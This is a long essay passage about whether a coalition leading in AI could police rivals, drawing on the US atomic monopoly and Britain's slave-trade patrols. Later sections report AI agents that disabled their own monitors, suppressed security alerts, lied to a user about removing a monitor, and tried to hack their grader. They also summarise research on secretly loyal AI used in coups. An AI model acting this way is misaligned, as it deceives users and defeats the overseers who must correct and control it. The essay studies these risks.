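The nuclear history blog Restricted Data reports that in September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked Groves for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The arsenal passed 123 in 1949, the year the US monopoly ended, and 466 in 1952. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the armed forces had no teams in 1946 to assemble the few bombs they had, and they would have needed an estimated 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. A witness thought Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state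 of the stockpile in 1947.

A coalition could similarly have the best AI but too few chips, drones or trained staff to act on several continents at once.

### An offer and a threat

The United States also tried to get Soviet consent. In March 1946 government advisers produced the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). They doubted that inspectors alone could stop countries from secretly making bombs, because the job would require a great many inspectors and good scientists would not want to do detective work. They proposed that an international authority itself carry out the work that could lead to bombs.

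Bernard Baruch, a presidential adviser, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. The authority would control all dangerous atomic activities, and inspect and license the rest. Once adequate controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew. *Espionage During the Manhattan Project*, part of a history of the American weapons programme, reports that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as a trick to preserve the American monopoly.

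The objection had some merit. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and if the plan later collapsed, only the Americans would have had experience of making them. The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for Aschenbrenner's proposal that the leader in AI offer its rivals a share of the benefits in return for limits. The United States had nine bombs in the year it made its offer, and the Soviet government had already decided to build its own.

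Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed their country should never strike first. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950 as a weapon of dictators.

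There were also military reasons to refuse. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy review from April 1950, judged that an atomic attack could badly damage the Soviet Union but probably would not make it surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. A smaller raid on a few nuclear sites would have been difficult too. Gordin says the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and its analysts knew only some of the places where the nuclear work was going on. They also believed they had several more years before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

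### Why the forecasts were wrong

In October 1946, analysts at what became the CIA predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

Other forecasts of when the Soviets would build a bomb varied even more. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz expected in 1946 that it would take about five years. Groves told the Senate that a completely secret Soviet programme would probably need 15 to 20 years, and Truman thought the Soviets would never build one, according to War on the Rocks. Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates. Groves knew how much of the world's uranium the trust controlled, and most outside experts did not.

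The uranium figures misled the CIA too. Its analysts judged Soviet reserves from geological surveys made before the war, and they had no direct evidence of the usable ore the Soviets were mining in the Urals by 1946. They had a good source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. In January 1947 the source reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had another use for so much of it. Steury says each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

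The analysts saw that this pointed to two large reactors. But they calculated that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium to supply them, and concluded that the programme was going badly. In 1948 they admitted that they had underestimated Soviet reserves. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows that they then raised their forecast of Soviet bomb production, but still gave mid-1953 as the probable date of the first bomb.

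A coalition could make the same mistake with chips. If its analysts are sure that their embargo has left an outsider with only 50,000 chips, they may dismiss signs of a project that needs 100,000.

Spies also shortened the monopoly. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its important dimensions. Ted Hall, another physicist there, separately supplied much of the same information, which helped convince Soviet officials that it was genuine. *Espionage During the Manhattan Project* gives the usual estimate that such thefts saved the Soviet Union three to five years, although nobody knows for sure. If that is right, the first Soviet test would otherwise have come between 1952 and 1954, about when the CIA had forecast. The thefts probably saved less time if Gordin is correct that uranium and heavy industry caused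 most of the delay, since stolen bomb designs would have helped little with either.

Hall became a spy because he thought an American monopoly would be dangerous. An AI company working for a coalition might well employ people who felt the same way about the coalition's lead. American codebreakers did not find proof of the thefts until September 1949, after the Soviet test.

The Soviet government kept quiet about the test. Gordin suggests that it feared provoking an attack before it had built up a stockpile, although its foreign minister had hinted in 1947 that the atomic secret was no longer a secret. According to the Modern War Institute, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples from the explosion on paper filters. Some senior American officials still did not want to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. The National Security Archive notes that the detection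 network was an interim one, in routine operation only since that spring. The network could detect a bomb only after it had been built.

For years, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American technical advance, so the United States could neither keep its superiority nor take advantage of it.

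### Britain's patrols

Britain began its anti-slavery patrols in 1808 with two ships for more than 3,000 miles of West African coast, according to Forces News' *How The Royal Navy Helped Stop The Slave Trade*. It had fewer than ten ships there on average until 1835, about 15 until 1843, and about 30 from 1844 to the early 1850s. At their peak, the patrols took up over 14 per cent of the whole fleet, according to new research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, summarised in *The British War on Slavery* (2025) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

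Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade led to about 5,000 British deaths, mainly from disease, and cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year for 60 years. Ships, courts and diplomacy accounted for only 0.05 percentage points of that. Nearly all the rest came from giving up Britain's own slave trade and slave labour, which meant lost business, more expensive sugar and compensation for slave owners. Similarly, a coalition that obeyed its own rules might spend much less on policing others than it lost by not building the AI those rules prohibited.

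The navy caught about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, by Gwee and Tan's figures. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* puts the number freed at nearly 200,000, compared with about 3.2 million people whom slavers took from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. The navy therefore freed only about 5 or 6 per cent, depending on the figure used. If the ships that got through carried 400 people each, about 7,500 got through, nearly five for every ship the navy caught. The navy caught a larger share of the ships than it freed of the people, partly because it seized many ships before they had taken anyone on board.

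By the late 1840s, West Africa's slave exports had risen to more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record of the 1780s, even though the patrolling squadron had doubled in size. Britain was partly responsible, because in 1846 it repealed the extra duties on foreign sugar, and plantations in Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves to meet the new demand.

Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's persistence in fighting the slave trade mainly by its domestic politics. Many Protestants outside the established church thought God would punish England for slavery, and they often had enough votes to decide which party governed. A coalition that planned to police AI for decades would need supporters who were about as persistent.

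### Asking permission to search

In peacetime Britain had no general right to stop another country's merchant ships, however strong its navy was. To suppress the slave trade, it spent decades negotiating treaties that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the result as one of the first international treaty regimes whose members were prepared to enforce a humanitarian rule by military force. But many governments that had promised to end the trade saw searches as an attack on their sovereignty. As long as one of them refused to allow searches, slave ships could fly its flag to avoid them, and many flew the American one.

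Britain treated reluctant countries differently depending on how strong they were. In 1839 Parliament authorised searches of Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1842 Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. France had accepted mutual searches in 1831, but Britain agreed to suspend them in 1845 because of French public anger. In 1841 Britain claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but it backed down after the United States objected fiercely. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the quarrel with France also contributed indirectly to the Crimean War, because it pushed Britain towards an alliance with Russia that made the tsar overconfident.

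Brazil was weak enough for Britain to coerce. By the mid-nineteenth century, nearly 80 per cent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under the Brazilian or Portuguese flag. After Brazil declared in 1845 that its treaty with Britain had lapsed, the British Parliament let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships anyway. In 1850 Parliament defeated a motion to end the patrols (Sullivan, *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*). That June, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships and the depots on shore. By September Brazil had passed a new law against the trade, and this time it enforced the ban.

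The trade ended when the countries that bought slaves stopped letting them in. France freed the slaves in its colonies after the revolution of 1848. The United States agreed to mutual searches in 1862, during its civil war, and Cuba banned imports in 1867. Gwee and Tan think the patrols were at best modestly successful, while Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the trade. Both can be right, because the 80 per cent includes the effect of pressure on Brazil and Cuba. Britain achieved much more by making Brazil's government police its own coast than by chasing ships one at a time. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a more critical account, still concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

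### How the two cases compare

| | American atomic monopoly | British campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Length of lead | About four years | All 60 years of the campaign |
| Detection | Misjudged the project's progress; found the first test within weeks | Could see ships at sea, but not always prove whose they were |
| Cost | Tens of millions of dollars to buy up ore; a preventive war would have cost far more | About 0.05% of national income a year for enforcement, 1.78% in all; 5,000 lives |
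| Use of force | None against the Soviet programme | Against Portugal and Brazil, but rarely against France or the United States |
| Consent of others | Belgium's for ore; the Soviet Union's for inspections, which it refused | Search treaties, and enforcement by the countries that imported slaves |

The length of the lead explains only part of the difference. Britain had the strongest navy throughout and still took 43 years to end the slave trade to Brazil. Both Britain and the United States also held back from using force against countries that could seriously harm them or their allies. China today is much more like the Soviet Union of 1949 than the Brazil of 1850, and it already has nuclear weapons.

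A lead in AI may give a coalition more power than the atomic monopoly gave the United States. AI can search satellite images for a hidden factory, which a bomb cannot do. The Americans also needed scarce plutonium or enriched uranium for every bomb, whereas a coalition with enough chips could run thousands of copies of a model as soon as the model was finished. Chips should also be easier to control than uranium ore, because only a few factories can make the best chips, while uranium turned out to be reasonably plentiful.

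In other ways AI is harder to police than the bomb was. The Modern War Institute expects no sign like the radioactive dust from a bomb test when somebody first runs a superintelligence, and people may take time to agree that one exists. Governments ran the American and Soviet bomb projects in isolation, but private companies lead in AI and some publish their models.

The comparison with policing the slave trade fails for different reasons. A slave ship spent weeks at sea, where a patrol could find it, while a stolen model can be sent across an ocean in minutes. Each capture could free people even if the next five ships escaped, but catching one forbidden AI project in six would be nearly useless if a single one could cause a catastrophe.

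Britain gave up its own slave trade before it tried to stop other countries', but French and American critics still suspected that its searches of ships were a cover for British control of the seas. A coalition that kept the most advanced AI for itself while forbidding it to others would give outsiders much more reason for suspicion.

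## Who would have the right to do this, and who would control the enforcers?

People often discuss two separate questions under the name of legitimacy: whether the policing would be justified, and whether it could work without outsiders' acceptance. A coalition could be right to police AI and still fail because too few people would help it, or it could find plenty of help for something it had no right to do.

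### What does the law allow?

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Charter has two main exceptions. A state may defend itself, or help another state do so, if an armed attack occurs. The Security Council may also authorise force against a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto this. China and Russia are permanent members, so the Council would not authorise a raid on either.

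Many governments think a state may also defend itself just before an attack begins. The usual test comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A forbidden training run hardly meets this test, because it is not an attack and may be months from completion. Israel called its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor self-defence, but the Security Council condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favour.

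Some lawyers would relax the test and let a state act at its last good opportunity to prevent an attack. The coalition could then argue that it had to strike before the model existed, since afterwards the owner could copy it anywhere. But China could make the same argument about an American project. If the coalition had a large lead, China might have the better claim, because the coalition's project would be closer to completion.

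Gentler measures are easier to justify legally. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, but it did not find that the American trade embargo broke the general rule against intervening in other countries' affairs. A chip embargo is therefore probably lawful unless it violates a trade agreement. Sabotage is harder to classify. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet as a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but they disagree about whether it was an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to defend itself by force.

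Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects more broadly to American leadership. It argues that other countries should care whether a state is aggressive abroad, not whether it is autocratic at home, and that China's record abroad is much better than America's. It cites America's wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its seizure of Venezuela's president and its threat to take Greenland by force. It also complains that Amodei's 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI never mentions the United Nations. Its comparison of the two countries leaves out China's military pressure on Taiwan and on its neighbours in the South China Sea. But even without preferring China, Denmark, which is responsible for Greenland's defence, could doubt that the United States would use a decisive lead in AI only against data centres.

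### Can the danger justify breaking the rule?

Someone could accept that a raid was illegal and still think it right. If a project had a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, its expected death toll would be 80 million. Most people would have had no say in taking that risk, so the complaint that policing ignores consent applies to the forbidden project too.

The same arithmetic can count against force. Suppose a raid only delayed the project, and lowered the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. It would save 8 million lives on average. If it also had a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would kill 10 million on average. The benefit of the raid is much larger if we count the future generations that extinction would prevent, but we would still need a reason to think that an embargo or an offer would not have worked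 as well.

Each government would make its own guess about how dangerous a project is. If ten states could launch a raid, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a deadly one and attacking it, the chance of at least one attack would be about 40 per cent. Requiring several governments to agree would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also delay action against a dangerous project.

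The argument from catastrophe weakens if the coalition keeps building what it forbids to others. If the main danger is misuse by terrorists or dictators, it matters who owns the AI, and the coalition might reasonably trust itself more than them. But the coalition's own project is dangerous for the same reason as everyone else's if the main danger is that nobody can control the AI.

An exemption could still be justified if the coalition's new AI prevented more danger than it created. Suppose outsiders' projects carry a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and the coalition's carries 5 per cent. With its new AI, the coalition could cut the outsiders' risk to 3 per cent, leaving a total of about 8 per cent. If it stopped its own project and policed with the AI it already had, it might cut the outsiders' risk only to 6 per cent, but its own project would add nothing to that, so in this example it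 should stop.

Countries sometimes accept unequal rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Those members agreed in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign it and built its own bombs. A coalition that imposed its rule by force would give every outsider the same reason to object as India, without offering the kind of bargain that persuaded most other countries to join the treaty.

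Foreigners would also have less protection than the coalition's own citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei considers it entirely illegitimate for a democracy to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against its own people. Yet he wants democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and would use superior AI to win an information war against them. Chinese citizens could not vote against such operations, because they have no vote in the United States and no free elections at home.

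### Which jobs need willing help?

A coalition with a large lead in AI could photograph foreign data centres, break into their networks and bomb the ones it found, even if nearly everyone else disapproved. But policing AI development for decades would depend much more on people who could refuse to help.

| Job | Who has to help | What they can do if they object |
|---|---|---|
| Finding concealed sites | Informants inside the project | Stay silent or give false information |
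| Reaching distant targets | Governments with bases or airspace nearby | Refuse permission |
| Tracing chips | Customs officers and data centre owners | Withhold or falsify records |
| Maintaining an embargo | Suppliers in allied countries | Sell to outsiders |
| Building and running the AI | The coalition's own engineers | Resign, protest or leak |

A single refusal may not stop an operation. In 1986, France, Spain and Italy would not let American bombers cross their territory on the way from Britain to Libya. The bombers flew around them, adding about 1,300 miles each way, and carried out the raid. In 2003, Turkey's parliament would not let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The United States had to give up its plan for a large ground attack from the north, but it still overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks.

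Engineers can refuse too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Other companies took over the work, and in 2026 Maven helped the American military choose targets in Iran. A coalition might find it harder to replace engineers if only two or three companies could build its best models.

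Informants are probably the most sensitive to whether a rule seems fair. A Chinese engineer who thinks her employer's project could kill everyone has a reason to report it to a body that enforces the same limit everywhere. She has much less reason to risk prison for a foreign government that is building the same thing.

The coalition also needs governments to keep cooperating. Closing off both chips and rented computing could require the cooperation of nine. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of cooperating in any given year, the chance of all nine cooperating would be about 63 per cent over one year and about 10 per cent over five. The coalition could try to win back a government that left, but outsiders might have bought many chips by then.

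### The trouble with planning to stop everyone else

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that a plan to shut down every rival can do harm long before anyone carries it out. He was criticising the idea that an AI company should use its AI for a pivotal act, perhaps by hacking its competitors or sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware.

Such a company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and other organisations would not want to work with them. As the team grew, its members would know one another less well and might suspect newcomers who questioned the plan. Once they had powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Employees who left would take news of the plan to other companies, which would have reason to fear an attack and to take more risks to get ahead.

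Critch accepted much of the case for pivotal acts. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one project would probably build an unsafe system eventually if the world let them all continue. He thought humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, including one caused by an irresponsible country, but he did not want AI developers to build or hold these weapons. He thought a company that had developed a surprising capability should show it to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, since they could then help regulate it.

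One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts understand this option but are more pessimistic about persuading governments. The commenter added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suggested that every strategy needs some mixture of technical and political ability, and that a group with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this framing. It also describes fairly well the small coalition's hope of using a technical lead to make up for a lack of political support.

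*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) suggests instead that several states and companies could each build part of an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that shut down rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. Critch thought this would be safer than one institution doing everything, because the change would happen piece by piece and alarm fewer people.

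Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such acts are. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it located a rogue AI in China or Russia, where shutting it down might amount to firing a weapon into the country.

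Yudkowsky's questions apply to any system of policing, no matter how many governments share the work. Sharing it would at least make it harder for one government to turn the system against the others. Critch's worries about staff apply more to a company than to a state, because armies and intelligence agencies already employ people for hostile work. But rivals would fear a state with such a plan at least as much as a company with one.

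Evidence of danger has since persuaded some outsiders, as Critch hoped. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that recent incidents have added to calls for tighter oversight in the United States and abroad. But President Trump has urged the industry to police itself.

### Could the coalition control its own AI?

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that an entente would fail because nobody could control the AI that the winner of the race built. If the West raced to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks, he expected China to race as well and both to neglect safety. One of them would then probably build AGI before anyone knew how to control it. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because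 both sides would lose if either one finished.

He thought most alignment work taught language models not to say bad things, without changing what they wanted. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and considered research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan.

Tegmark wanted regulators to demand numerical safety guarantees, as they do for other dangerous technologies. He said a nuclear reactor must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of meltdown per year. A coalition that accepted a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI in a year would be accepting a probability 50,000 times as high as that limit, with much more at stake.

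Tegmark accepted some coercion. He wanted the United States and China each to restrict their companies to "tool AI" that people can control, and then to strong-arm the rest of the world into following similar standards. Smaller countries would still have little say, but the enforcers would obey the rule themselves.

A commenter replied that it depends on whether losing control of AI or living under permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. The commenter guessed that Amodei sees a 5 to 25 per cent chance of losing control and, if nobody acts to prevent it, a 50 to 75 per cent chance of permanent authoritarian rule. Someone with those beliefs could think the race very dangerous and still want to win it. Tegmark's conclusion is much harder to reject if the winner will probably lose control of its AI.

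There is more evidence about control now than in 2024. Amodei describes the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective". Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the agents tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

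In October OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). On 3 October an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the workplace chat as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent that was moving a program removed its monitor to make the program match another version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

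Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. The Korea Times identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and says OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too persistently to finish their tasks, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. When OpenAI released Astra in September, *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) had reported that the model was both more capable and better at avoiding monitoring.

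These were failures in ordinary coding jobs, and they don't show that the agents wanted power or freedom. But policing would give agents more opportunities to fail this way. A coalition would run huge numbers of agents in secret and train many of them to disable other people's security systems. If agents weakened their own monitors in one job out of 100,000, a coalition running a million jobs a day would have ten cases a day to find.

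Supporters of a lead reply that it gives developers time to fix such problems. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the faults that researchers need to understand. In his November essay, Amodei adds that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong.

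OpenAI has shown that a leading company can pause training for a while. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said its unreleased models had shown "various degrees of misalignment". The company had also paused the training of Astra for two weeks, about 15 per cent of the 93 days by which the best open model trailed in December. That pause did not prevent an Astra agent from removing its monitor in October.

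More time would probably help, but the coalition would need its most powerful AI for its hardest tasks. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to make factories, minerals and alliances unimportant.

### Whom would the AI obey?

An AI that followed orders perfectly could help a few people take over the coalition. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how this might happen once AI surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. Today, even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who could replace them with AI would need far fewer supporters.

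Davidson and his co-authors describe three sources of danger:

- Armed forces or governments might use AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Under pressure from a rival, for example, an army might rush to deploy robots that have to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
- AI might be secretly loyal to somebody. The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to later ones, until the armed forces were using a model that would take part in a coup.
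- A few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to design weapons, take control of military robots or plan a seizure of power by political means. Past coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, if the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Policing would make some of these dangers worse. The coalition would want to withhold its best models from the public, share them with only a few people and perhaps combine its companies into one secure project. Davidson and his co-authors warn that a single project would have no equally capable rivals to check its models for secret loyalties, and that the government and armed forces would depend on one supplier. They accept that centralising could slow the race, improve security and allow more spending on safety, but recommend it only if it is necessary to reduce other risks.

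The coalition's power over other countries would also make a coup more rewarding. Whoever seized control of the leading state might gain control of much of the world, and could use AI to keep it indefinitely. Outsiders who had accepted the coalition's rule because they trusted its elected leaders would then have rulers nobody had elected.

A coup could also increase the danger that Tegmark described. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI had its own aims, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to pursue them.

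### Would the coalition stay together?

The coalition might also split after it had won. Davidson worried that a majority of the winning bloc might outgrow the other members, just as the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world. Suppose the bloc has an output of 55, of which the United States produces 25 and one ally produces 5. Together, the two would produce 30, more than half of the total, and could try to outgrow the remaining members. If they succeeded, the United States would produce five-sixths of the pair's output and would no longer need the ally.

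Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States agreed to work on it together and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress severely restricted sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. Britain gave up its say over American use of the bomb in 1948 and tested its own in 1952. The two countries remained close allies, but Britain had lost the wartime partnership.

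The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments could try to avoid Britain's position by keeping control of the chipmaking machines and memory chips the coalition needs. Before giving up any of that control, they would probably want equal access to the coalition's best models and a vote on when to use force. Each condition would make the coalition fairer to its members but slower to act.

### Who should set the pace?

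Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the access that employees have. They would check whether the companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the companies' finished models and how they were trained. Anthropic has already committed to this, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other leading companies.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He thinks evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the people around them would soon apply for jobs at the company. If they earned as much as Anthropic's employees, the same investors might end up paying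 both groups. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron, one of its largest clients.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Amodei, who does ask governments to make the evaluations compulsory. It applies better to voluntary schemes. OpenAI said in September that it would develop safety standards with other leading laboratories "with or without government support", though it also promised to push for global standards on when AI development should slow or stop. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out all his proposals would benefit Anthropic.

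A government that used a company's AI to police the world would also have a conflict of interest. It might not want its inspectors to find a fault that would force it to switch off the model and lose its lead. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want several institutions to oversee any central project, including courts, legislators from all major parties and, ideally, allied countries.

They also propose more technical safeguards. Independent auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, with access to the training data and, if possible, the code. Different teams would control different stages of development. After training a model, a developer would store a digital fingerprint of its weights in several places, so that others could tell if anyone had altered the weights. The armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and nobody would command enough autonomous weapons to stage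 a coup alone.

The paper acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove some of these safeguards. It answers that a government cannot change its contracts with AI companies by itself, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Leaders also have a reason to support the safeguards now, while they don't know who will be in a position to attempt a coup. This seems a good reason to adopt them before a coalition gains a large lead, because afterwards its leaders will have a better idea of who would benefit from a coup.

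The safeguards would give outsiders less protection. One of the more speculative proposals would forbid fully autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens but still allow their use abroad. Another would have AI refuse illegal hacking. Governments may still want to hack foreign adversaries, and the recommended safeguards for those cases are detailed records and review by several people, all of whom could belong to the coalition.

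Outsiders might trust the coalition more if they could inspect it. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let international inspectors into American civilian nuclear plants, to answer complaints that the planned non-proliferation treaty would burden only countries without nuclear weapons. The offer did not cover military sites. A coalition could open its commercial data centres on similar terms, but outsiders would have more reason to worry about the data centres it kept closed.
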